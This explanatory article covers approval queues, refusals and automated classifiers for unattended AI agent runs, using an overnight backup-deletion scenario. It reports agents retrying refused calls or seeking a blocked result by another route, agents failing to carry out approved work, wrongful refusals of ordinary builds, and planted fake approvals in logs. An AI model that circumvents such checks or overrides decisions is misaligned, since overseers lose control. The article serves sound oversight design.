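Wrongful refusals need the same reporting. Claude Code v2.1.259 added the option for unattended runs, but it also applied rules against reading files to the text of shell commands. A rule that protected folders named "build" therefore blocked an ordinary build command in every mode. Anthropic reverted the change the next day. A team with a nightly build would have learned of the problem only from the list of refused calls or the missing build.

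When Dana reads her report at 07:30, she can examine the deletion command and run it herself. The log can then correctly name her as the requester.

### How agents react to a refusal

OpenAI has published figures from an internal deployment of Codex in which an automated reviewer handles requests to leave the sandbox. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent continued with a safer alternative, and after three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI labels the figures as illustrative, and seven cases are far too few to give a rate. They also come from work where the agent had a user to ask. In an unattended run, an agent that stops to ask has in effect ended the run, and any checks it hadn't reached stay undone.

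The evidence on retrying is indirect. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic twice changed Claude Code so that a refusal or a timeout would include an instruction not to repeat the call. This suggests that repeated calls were a nuisance, but doesn't show how common they were. Two other changes that season added instructions against pursuing a blocked result by another route, so operators should make sure that their rules cover the effect they want to prevent.

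### Limits on repeated attempts

The model may ignore an instruction not to retry, so the runtime also needs its own limits. Repeating a refused call does no damage by itself, because the runtime refuses it each time. But every attempt runs the model again, which costs money and takes time away from the rest of the job.

Claude Code's `--max-turns` option caps the number of rounds, which is otherwise unlimited. `--max-budget-usd` stops the run when its estimated spending reaches a chosen amount, although Anthropic warns that spending can exceed it.

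Some limits count refusals. After three deletion countdowns run out in a session, Claude Code stops showing them and immediately refuses further deletions of critical paths until someone sends a new message. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A scripted run without an approval tool has no person to ask, so the runtime keeps refusing and the agent keeps working. Users can't change those thresholds. Someone who wants the run to end after repeated refusals has to set a separate limit.

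A cap on the total number of rounds can stop the agent before it finishes useful work. If Dana allows ten rounds and the agent spends six asking to delete the same files, it may reach the cap before it has written the report. It would be better for the runtime to count refusals of the same action and, after the second or third, withdraw the deletion tool for the rest of the run. The agent would then still have enough rounds to report the full disk.

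## What does it take to hold a call until a person returns?

A refusal leaves Dana to run the deletion herself in the morning. If the runtime queues the call instead, she finds a request waiting, and her answer releases or cancels the deletion that the agent proposed at 02:07. To get that far, the runtime has to:

1. save the held call and the state of the run
2. notify someone who is allowed to decide
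3. wait, usually up to a deadline
4. check that the decision is genuine and covers this call
5. check that the facts behind the request are still true
6. execute the call once and resume the run.

### Saving the run

A program that waits in memory until morning loses its state if the machine restarts. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a more reliable method in the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK records the call without executing it, pauses at the end of the turn and returns a list of the calls that need a decision. The program can then convert the run's state to text, store it in a database and shut down. After someone has decided, perhaps days later, the program loads the text and resumes the run where it stopped.

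Requests from sub-agents appear in the same list, so a person who deals only with the parent agent still sees them. Dana can also answer one request at a time. If she approves the deletion and leaves the restart undecided, the deletion goes ahead and the run pauses again.

The saved state includes the application's own data, so a password a developer left there also ends up in the database. If Dana's company changes the agent's definition or upgrades the SDK during a long wait, the new code may not work with the saved state. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old SDK installed alongside the new one.

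The SDK lets a program keep a tool approved for the rest of the run, and it saves that choice with the state. This option needs particular care because if Dana's approval screen offered it and she chose it for the deletion tool, the resumed agent could delete more files without asking her.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers much longer waits. The company's Workflows service can hold a task for months or years without keeping the agent running. In Cloudflare's example, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval, with a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24. The code for handling the deadline checks whether an approval came back and stops with an error if none did. The basic example on the same page omits that check. If the waiting function returns nothing at the deadline, as the fuller code assumes, code copied from the basic example would process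 the expense without anyone's approval.

Cloudflare has another method for agents that write a short program to call their tools. The runtime stops the program just before a call that needs approval. Once someone approves, it runs the same program again from the beginning, but takes the results of completed calls from a log. This keeps the program from sending the same email twice, but it also gives the program old information. If Dana's agent listed the backup files at 02:07, the resumed program would still use that list at 09:00.

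Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, stores each session. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a session with a held call normally goes idle and waits indefinitely, and a developer can set up an automatic message for when that happens. Dana would allow or deny each call separately, and the agent would receive any explanation she gave for a denial. A call from one branch of a larger workflow, however, waits only until the workflow finishes with that branch. The session may also stay active while other branches work, in which case it sends no idle notice, and a program that watches only for idle sessions could miss the request.

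The agent can keep working while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which the agent receives a reference number for the held call and an estimate of the wait, then works on other tasks until a message brings the decision. Dana's agent, for example, could check the remaining machines.

### Asking someone who isn't at the screen

An email can notify Dana that a call is waiting, but a click on the email's link is weak evidence that she clicked it. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard the OpenID Foundation completed in 2021, sends the request to a device the person has already registered, usually a phone.

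CIBA relies on an identity provider, the server that holds people's accounts and checks who they are. The runtime tells the provider whom to ask. The provider replies at once with a request number and a lifetime in seconds, then contacts Dana's phone. If she confirms her identity and agrees, the provider issues an access token, a digital pass that the runtime can show to the backup service. The runtime can get the result in three ways:

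- In poll mode, the runtime keeps asking the provider. Until Dana answers, it receives an "authorization pending" error. It has to leave five seconds between attempts unless the provider sets another interval, and longer if the provider tells it to slow down.
- In ping mode, the provider sends a short notice when there is a result, and the runtime collects it.
- In push mode, the provider sends the token itself.

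If Dana taps "no", the runtime gets an "access denied" error. If she doesn't answer before the request expires, the error is "expired token" and the runtime has to make a new request. Neither outcome produces a token, so the deletion stays blocked as long as the backup service requires one. In push mode the provider doesn't have to report an expiry, so the runtime needs its own timer.

CIBA is better suited to short waits than to overnight ones. The sample response in the standard gives the user 120 seconds, and with that limit a request sent at 02:07 would expire unless the alert woke Dana in time to respond. It would be better for the runtime to keep the deletion in its own queue and send a CIBA request when she is likely to be awake.

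A token usually grants a type of access for a period, as an authorisation kept by polkit does, so a token for the backup service might also cover a second deletion. CIBA lets the runtime send a brief message to the phone, such as "delete 14 backups, request 4471", but fourteen file names with dates and sizes won't fit. The runtime has to show the approver those details somewhere else and keep its own record of what she agreed to.

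### Deadlines and full queues

A session that waits indefinitely never loses a request, but people can forget that it is waiting. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run. It proposes stricter rules for holding an action and separates two reasons for doing so.

A "step-up" call, like Dana's deletion, needs a person's approval. A "deferred" call is one the system can't yet judge because information is missing or contradictory. In Errico's example, an agent starts changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, and nothing in the session explains why. More information might settle that case without involving anyone.

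AARM requires a time limit for both deferred and step-up calls. When a deferred call times out, the default must be denial, and no setting may let the call through. For a step-up call, Errico only recommends denial. The difference is small in practice, because a step-up call must stay blocked until a decision arrives. An implementation that ignored the recommendation could keep the call waiting or send it to another approver, but couldn't execute it. Still, the two rules look reversed, since step-up calls are the ones that somebody decided a person must see.

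AARM makes a later call wait if it needs the output of a deferred one, while unrelated calls should continue. The same rule would suit Dana's two step-up calls, since the restart depends on the deletion.

AARM also caps the number of deferred calls in a session. Once a session reaches the operator's limit, the system denies further calls instead of deferring them. Without a cap, an agent that runs all weekend could leave hundreds of requests for Monday, and whoever found them would be tempted to approve them all. But if trivial requests fill the queue, the system could deny an important one that comes later, which is another reason to move harmless calls to the allow list.

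In OpenAI's SDK, Dana's approval releases the call, but *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes that the system evaluate the call again before executing it, with her approval as one of the facts the policy considers. If the company had banned the deletion of backups at 08:00, the second evaluation would stop the call despite her approval at 09:00.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the policy version when the transaction begins and checks the approval against that version. The record is easier to audit because the reviewer and the final check use the same rules. But the 08:00 ban wouldn't apply to a transaction that began at 02:07. Claude Managed Agents has a similar gap, because a session keeps the tool settings it started with and later changes affect only new sessions. Faramesh's rule is safer for a call that may wait all night.

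These rules are proposals, and Errico reports no test of a working AARM system. Fatmi tested a prototype on a single computer, where 64 workers submitted the same action a total of one million times and the system never executed it twice. That is decent evidence that the prototype prevents duplicates, but it doesn't show how the second evaluation would perform in a real company.

### Dana says yes at 09:00

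Suppose the runtime holds the deletion at 02:07 with a deadline of 10:00. The request lists fourteen backup files to delete, on the grounds that newer copies of all of them exist in off-site storage. At 06:00, a routine test finds that the off-site copy of the customer database is corrupt. One of the fourteen files is now the only good copy, but nothing updates the request. At 09:00, Dana reads it, sees a full disk and a sensible plan, and approves.

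Her approval is genuine, but if the runtime acts on it, the company loses its customer data. An old approval is dangerous because the person judged the situation described in the request, which may have changed by the time the action runs.

Part of the defence is to tie the approval to one action. The runtime can calculate a digest of the exact call, a short code that changes if the call changes. It shows Dana the call and stores the digest with her decision, her identity, an expiry time and a number that it will accept only once. Before executing anything, it calculates the digest again and compares it with the stored one. It then has to recheck the preconditions, the facts that made the action acceptable.

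| What the runtime checks | What it would catch | Dana's deletion at 09:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digest of the exact action | A different command or different files | Passes, because the files are the same fourteen |
| Approver | A yes from someone without the authority | Passes, because Dana may approve deletions |
| Expiry | A yes that comes too late | Passes, because the deadline is 10:00 |
| Single-use number | A second deletion on the same approval | Passes, because nobody has used it |
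| Preconditions | A change since the agent made the request | Fails, because one file has no other good copy |

Only the last check saves the database. *Agent-First Tool API* restores the saved call after approval so that its parameters can't change while it waits. That would stop the agent from adding a fifteenth file, but it wouldn't reveal that one of the original fourteen had become irreplaceable.

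The digest also has to cover the files the command would affect. If the agent proposed "delete everything in this folder older than 1 June", a digest of the command's text alone would still match at 09:00 even if someone had moved an old archive into the folder at 08:00. The runtime should therefore list the matching files before it asks Dana, and calculate the digest from their names and contents.

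The server should also take the approver's name from their login. The code in Cloudflare's sample approval screen sends the name "admin" no matter who presses the button, so a company that kept this code couldn't tell whether Dana or an intern had approved the deletion.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) combines several of these checks in a system called EffectMatch. It binds an approval to its source, the current state of the task, the policy and an expiry time, among other things, and a change in the state makes the approval invalid. Just before the action, the system marks the approval as used, so a retry or a second worker can't use it again. Any recheck covers only the facts that somebody thought to list, so EffectMatch would catch the lost copy only if the recorded state included the off-site backups.

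For Dana's deletion, that list should include a verified newer copy of each file and a disk that is still full. As with an advance rule, the runtime should check both itself immediately before the deletion. A copy can still fail in the seconds between the check and the deletion, so it would be better if the backup service itself blocked deletion of the last good copy of anything.

When the recheck fails, the runtime should send Dana a new request with an explanation of what has changed. It should not drop the one irreplaceable file and delete the other thirteen, because Dana approved a different list and might prefer to copy the database somewhere safe before anyone touches the rest.

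#### If the deletion breaks off halfway

Suppose the copy had been fine and the deletion had started, but the connection had dropped after seven files. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, an approval covers one operation with its exact arguments, and the runtime uses up the approval before calling the tool. Dana would therefore have to approve a second attempt even though the first had failed. Bindschaedler and colleagues retry automatically instead. They attach a key derived from the approval record to the request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice.

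The automatic retry is more convenient, but it depends on the backup service handling the key correctly. If the service doesn't support such keys, asking Dana again is safer, and she should see which seven files have gone.

#### Who holds the key

These checks only help if the agent can't bypass them. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that when a person approves an action on a screen but the agent holds the credential for it, the agent can act without the approval. In their design, a separate component holds the credential and calls the outside service only after finding a valid approval record. Dana's agent should likewise have no key that lets it delete backups directly.

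They tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 replayed traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, without a live system. They also ran their checker on artificial workflows with deliberate faults, such as a missing approval step, and it rejected the faulty plans. These results show that the records are feasible to build, but not whether the design would prevent mistakes at a company like Dana's.

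### Whether the answer takes effect

A queue can do all of this and still fail to follow the person's decision. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for this in an audit from November 2026. They checked whether approved work was done and rejected work was not, based on what had changed in the system, regardless of what the agent claimed. They assessed the model, the runtime and the workflow around them separately.

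#### Models

For the model tests, the researchers set up 100 situations in a simulated shop, where an agent could cancel orders or change addresses. They ran each situation twice with each of three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The two runs started from the same state and differed only in whether the user approved or rejected the action.

In the 300 runs with a rejection, no agent carried out the rejected action. In the 300 runs with an approval, agents left the work unfinished seven times, four with GPT-6.1-Sol and three with Claude Haiku 5.5. One agent with approval for two actions completed the first, then asked again about the second. Some of the seven are defensible. One agent found a price difference and asked the user to confirm, as Dana would want if the facts had changed.

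An agent that never did anything would have scored perfectly on the rejections, so a team that tests only whether "no" works will miss approved calls that the agent fails to carry out. These failures are easy to overlook in an unattended run. Suppose Dana approves a call at 09:00 and goes into a meeting. If the agent asks again instead of making the call, its question sits in the queue until she comes out.

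The researchers also tried repeating the exact approved action in the instructions. This raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the 30 tasks in this comparison. The improvement came from only three tasks, too few to rule out chance, and the change didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

#### Runtimes

Runtimes lost far more approvals than models did. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It saved the approval and the business data correctly, but when the pause came where parallel branches meet or where the workflow chooses a route, it didn't reschedule the approved step. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions ran.

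Half of the approvals failed, which shows that saving state isn't enough if the runtime loses track of unfinished work. The researchers repeated 42 source cases under conditions they had chosen, so the result doesn't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals in practice.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals when two arrived together. When Deng and colleagues approved two cancellations in one reply, the runtime carried out only one, in all three tasks and with every model. Approving them in separate replies worked. Dana has two requests waiting, so with the version they tested, she should answer the deletion and the restart separately. They found no such losses in valid replays through OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, another toolkit.

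The closest test to Dana's 09:00 problem involved a bank transfer in a toolkit called Agno. The user approved the transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the run resumed, another payment went out and the condition no longer held. Agno had saved the approval but never rechecked the condition, so its runtime executed the transfer in all four test cases with each of the three models, although the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of them.

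In another Agno test, the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one in a message sent as the run resumed. In all four cases, the runtime executed the old transfer before the agent processed the message. If Dana changes her mind at 09:05, a chat message saying "don't delete those after all" may therefore come too late. She needs a way to cancel the stored approval, and the runtime has to check for a cancellation before it executes the call. Under a similar rule in Faramesh, an operator can revoke a permission, and the system then blocks any execution that hasn't yet happened.

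#### Public workflows

Finally, the researchers tested published workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services into automatic processes. From an archive of 5,606, they chose 100 with approval steps they could interpret. They ran each workflow once with an approval and once with a rejection, intercepting its calls to outside services so that no real message went out. They set aside 33 workflows because at least one of the two runs didn't finish, two because approval didn't trigger the protected action, and six because the runs weren't comparable.

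Of the remaining 59, four carried out the protected action after the user had pressed "Reject". Three of these waited for an answer and then continued without checking it. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

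Four of the 59 workflows, about 7%, had the fault, but the researchers chose workflows that suited the test, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common the fault is among n8n users. It is more worrying that all four passed a check for an approval step, because anyone reviewing the diagram would have seen one in the right place.

Dana's company can run the same kind of test before it trusts its own queue. Somebody creates a worthless backup file, lets the agent propose to delete it, rejects the request and checks that the file is still there. Then they approve a second request and check that the file is gone. They should also try it with two requests at once, after a restart of the runtime, and with a precondition that fails during the wait. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because the faults in CrewAI and Google's kit were in code that the user never sees.

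The runtime should also keep an approved call on its list of unfinished work until it has confirmed the result. At 09:00 Dana's request would change from "waiting for approval" to "approved". It would change to "done" only when the files are gone and the service is writing data again. If it is still marked "approved" at lunchtime, she knows something went wrong after she answered.

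## When should a call be refused, and when should it wait?

A queue needs saved state, notices, deadlines and rechecks, so it is only worth building for calls that are worth more after a wait than after a refusal. For Dana's deletion, the two policies compare like this:

| | Refuse at 02:08 | Queue until Dana answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deletion | Lost, unless somebody runs it again | Kept, ready to run after a yes |
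| The other checks | Continue at once | Continue only if the runtime can work around a held call |
| Left over in the morning | An entry in the report | A saved run and an open request |
| Main risk | Dana overlooks the entry and the disk stays full | Dana approves something out of date, or approves in a hurry |

Refusing a call does little harm when the agent has another way to reach its goal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a wrongful refusal in that mode leads to a single retry, because the agent usually finds an alternative. Dana's agent has no other way to deal with a full disk, but it can check other machines.

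Queueing makes more sense when a refusal would waste work. If an agent has spent six hours preparing a set of files and needs approval only to publish them, a refusal could mean repeating that work.

### A simple cost model

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from a real system. Waiting is worth q(V − sL) − c, and refusing the call and rerunning the job later is worth R.

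| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | Chance that somebody answers in time | 0.6 |
| V | Value the action still has when it runs | 100 |
| s | Chance that the action is out of date and runs anyway | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if that happens | 1,000 |
| c | Fixed cost of holding the call | 10 |
| R | Value of refusing now and rerunning later | 40 |

The expected loss from an outdated action is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, half of what the action is worth. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × (100 − 50) − 10 = 20. Refusing yields 40, so it is the better choice.

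Now suppose the runtime rechecks the facts just before it executes the call, which cuts s to 0.005 and the expected loss to 5. Waiting then yields 0.6 × (100 − 5) − 10 = 47, more than refusal does. The two policies yield the same when s is about 0.017, or one outdated action in sixty.

In this example, faster answers alone can't make waiting better than refusal, because the recheck must also catch outdated actions. With s at 0.05, waiting would yield only 40, the same as refusal, even if Dana were certain to answer. If the recheck caught every outdated action, waiting would still lose unless the chance of an answer were above one half.

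The size of the possible loss matters just as much. If an out-of-date call would do little damage, with L at 50, waiting yields 48.5 without a recheck. A restart is closer to this case than a deletion.

In the model, every timely answer is a yes and an expired request is worth nothing. The second assumption slightly undervalues waiting, since Dana could still rerun the job after the deadline. That would add at most 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the value of waiting. In the original example, waiting would then be worth 36, which is still less than refusal.

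A company can estimate some of these numbers from its own records. The share of held calls that somebody answers before the deadline gives q. The share of approved calls that fail the recheck shows how often requests go out of date overnight. The company can't read L from a log, because L depends on what the company would lose if the action went wrong.

The model also covers only one call at a time. When many calls wait together, each one delays the others, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice that a request is out of date.

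### The morning backlog

Dana can easily deal with two requests, but if her company's agents produced 40 held calls an hour from 23:00 to 07:00, she would have 320 to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take her 2 hours 40 minutes without a break.

Thirty seconds per request is a reasonable guess for a reviewer who reads the evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or denied an agent's requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, and between 33 and 39 seconds when the screen also showed the user's instructions and the task history. At those speeds, 320 requests would take about 1.5 to 3.5 hours.

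If Dana starts at 08:00 and takes the oldest requests first, the deletion from 02:07 is roughly the 125th. She reaches it just after 09:00, so the service has been down for an extra hour while she approved requests that could have waited. The queue should therefore rank requests by how much harm a delay would cause.

If the agents keep producing 40 requests an hour while Dana works, reviewing 120 an hour shortens the queue by only 80, so she needs four hours to clear it. If she can spare only one hour a day, the overnight requests alone add 200 to the backlog every day.

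Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out the mathematics for teams that check AI output. If incoming work uses a share ρ of the reviewers' capacity, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), other things being equal. This ratio is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The wait also grows when tasks vary more in length, so a few requests that need a long investigation hold up the rest.

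They also derive the less obvious result that a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long. Every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so it makes sense to examine only the riskier ones and let more through unchecked. Hurried approval can therefore be a reasonable response to a bad queue, and telling Dana to be more careful won't shorten it. The result is theoretical, though, and their model assumes that reviewers are working while tasks arrive at random, whereas an overnight queue fills up while nobody is working.

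### How carefully people review requests

The 93% figure that Morph repeated comes from Anthropic's article on auto mode, which uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention to what they approve over time. But a high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. If 93% of requests are fine, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 93% of them. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers have to include requests that a person should reject.

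Hossain and colleagues did this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
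| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Much of the 55% is due to missing information. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from data that the user said not to share. Even a careful reviewer could not tell that from a short description. The improvement from the third screen to the fourth is less certain, because the range of plausible effects includes zero. In a real queue, far fewer than half the requests would be bad, so reviewers might be less alert than the volunteers were.

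In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who work outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the action, with 88% letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight and 35% letting it permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, Dana would finish her 320 requests in 42 minutes.

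Yan's results don't support the idea that people read more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. This isn't a clean comparison, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, moving harmless calls to the allow list will save Dana time without guaranteeing that she reads the remaining ones closely.

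Many software developers seem to know that they approve agent actions without much thought. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, so care in one task doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. They had suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

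In a survey of 115 practitioners (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve by default. More encouragingly for Dana's backups, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported and may well be flattering.

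*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts poor user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of things that went wrong. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

#### Evidence on backlogs

The nearest evidence on backlogs comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents, over seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

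Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. They also found only a weak link between waiting time and approval, which may be due to chance, so their data doesn't show that waiting longer makes a request more likely to be approved. Approving a pull request is also less risky than approving Dana's deletion, because a team can usually reverse a code change.

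None of these studies tested people on requests that had built up overnight. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes in Yan's study and about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' study, while Dana would need 2 hours 40 minutes.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated longer stretches of reviewing. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions skipped the reviewer. By these rules, Dana would reach the floor at her 65th request, long before the deletion. But Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it and lists a study with real reviewers as future work, so we can't infer from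 the simulation how fast real reviewers tire.

### Keeping the queue reviewable

Without good general evidence, a company can test its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. Dana's company could plant a request to delete a backup that has no other copy. If she approves it, the agent has more freedom in practice than the company's policy allows.

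*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes capping each person's review load. When requests exceed the cap, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Pausing is the easiest of these for an unattended run, since no extra reviewers are awake.

The queue should hold only as many requests as Dana has time to review carefully. If she has an hour each morning, the limit should be no more than 120. But at 40 requests an hour, the queue would be full by 02:00, seven minutes before the deletion. The company should reserve some places for calls with serious consequences and refuse routine calls once the remaining places are full.

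### Products that wait and products that don't

Conduction's *Approvals* gives two reasons why Hermiq, the company's agent product, holds a run. The schedule may require approval, or the agent may have tried to use a tool that writes or destroys data without a standing grant for it. A held run never starts by itself later. Hermiq notifies an approver through Nextcloud, a file-sharing and office platform, and permission to see a request doesn't include permission to decide it. Conduction tells users who approve the same thing every day to grant it once instead, which keeps the queue shorter.

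Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode never waits. The choice between refusing a call and making it wait depends on which outcome the company would rather risk. An overnight run may do nothing under Hermiq, while under `dontAsk` it may finish without its most important step.

Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, also pauses a run until the user approves or denies the call in the chat session, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. To avoid such stalls, Snowflake advises users to watch a new task run once and approve the tools it asks for. This works for calls that come up every time. If Dana tried it one afternoon with plenty of disk space, the agent would not ask to delete anything, so its first deletion request would still come at 02:07.

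Anthropic's desktop app and cloud service handle scheduled tasks differently. The desktop app notifies the user when a task starts, and the user can open the session and answer any prompts. It also lets the user choose a permission mode for each task. The cloud service doesn't offer that choice, so someone who wants a nightly job to refuse calls instead of waiting should check where the job will run.

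### Mixed policies

A runtime can refuse the call but save the command as a proposal, along with the reasons for it. If Dana approves the proposal in the morning, Dana uses it to start a new run, which reads the disk again and makes a fresh list of files, rather than releasing the old call. This removes the need for saved state and most of the danger of acting on outdated facts. It also raises R in the cost model, because the job becomes easier to rerun. If R rises from 40 to 50, refusal beats even the queue with a recheck, which yielded 47. Proposals can pile up too, but if nobody reads one, the only consequence is that the work doesn't get done.

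For Dana's deletion, this is probably the best choice. The agent needs only a minute or two to list the backups again, so the company gains little by keeping the old call pending.

The runtime can also wait briefly and refuse the call if nobody answers. The company then still has the value of a rerun, so this policy is worth q(V − sL) + (1 − q)R − c. It beats an immediate refusal when q(V − sL − R) is greater than c. Over five minutes the facts have little time to change, so we can treat s as zero. If the wait costs only 1, V is 100 and R is 40, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an answer is above one in sixty. Alerting an on-call engineer by phone could easily raise the chance above that. If the runtime notifies nobody, the chance is practically zero and the wait only delays the rest of the run.

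Finally, the runtime can hold the whole run before it starts, as Hermiq does when a schedule requires approval. The agent then can't leave a job half finished, for example by pausing backups and then being unable to restart them. But it also can't do the harmless work. Dana's servers would go unchecked all night, and no one would know that a disk was full until she had approved the run.

This policy is better for a run with one purpose and a known list of effects. If an agent pays suppliers on the last night of the month, someone can check the list of payments beforehand and approve or reject the whole run. The company could send that request at 16:00, while the approver is still at work. For the servers, it could keep the nightly checks and add an 08:00 run for any cleanup that needs Dana's approval.

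## Can an automated reviewer stand in for the absent person?

With an automated reviewer, Dana's company doesn't have to choose between refusing the call at 02:08 and waiting until 09:00 for an answer. A second model judges the proposed call within seconds, and the runtime then executes or refuses it. An ordinary program could also review the call by checking fixed conditions, such as whether a newer copy of each backup exists. But that is close to a rule written in advance, so the dispute is mostly about using models as reviewers.

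### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, many calls never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory go ahead without review, except edits to certain protected paths. Calls that match a narrow allow rule also skip review. Claude Code disables allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest calls through unreviewed. Most other shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier.

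Dana's deletion would never reach the classifier, because it matches her ask rule and auto mode still prompts for those calls. A scripted run therefore blocks it as before. Anthropic explains that a user who sets an explicit ask rule wants to be prompted. Approvals that an organisation requires for connected services bypass the classifier for a similar reason.

Suppose Dana removes her ask rule so that the classifier can decide. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, including the old backups. This is a "soft" denial, so a written exception or a user's message describing the exact action can override it. "Hard" denials, such as the one against sending private data outside, allow no exceptions. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean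 up the repo" doesn't. Dana's instruction in March to deal with routine faults is as vague as "clean up the repo", so the classifier should block the deletion.

### What the classifier can read

Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups. They leave out the results of those calls and anything the agent wrote about them.

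Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because hostile text usually enters through them. If an attacker planted a fake administrator approval for the deletion in Dana's service logs, the classifier would never read it. Leaving out the agent's own text keeps the agent from arguing for its proposal. In Anthropic's tests, including both kinds of text also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

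The classifier has to evaluate Dana's deletion without the dates of the files or the state of the disk, so it can't determine whether the agent chose the right fourteen files. A company can supply some of this information through a hook that attaches a note to a tool result. For example, the hook could check the off-site storage and list in the note which backups have a verified newer copy.

Users can also tighten the review in their own words. If Dana writes "don't delete anything until I've looked", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deletions, even ones its default rules would allow. The agent can't lift the restriction by concluding that she has looked. But the classifier reads her sentence from the conversation at each check, not from a stored rule, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. This is a particular risk for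 an agent that runs all night, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

### No verdict, and repeated blocks

The reviewer may also be unavailable at 02:07. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions, and Claude Code denies any action if the server returns no verdict. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, a scripted run ends with an error, according to Anthropic. Neither the deletion nor Dana's remaining checks would then run.

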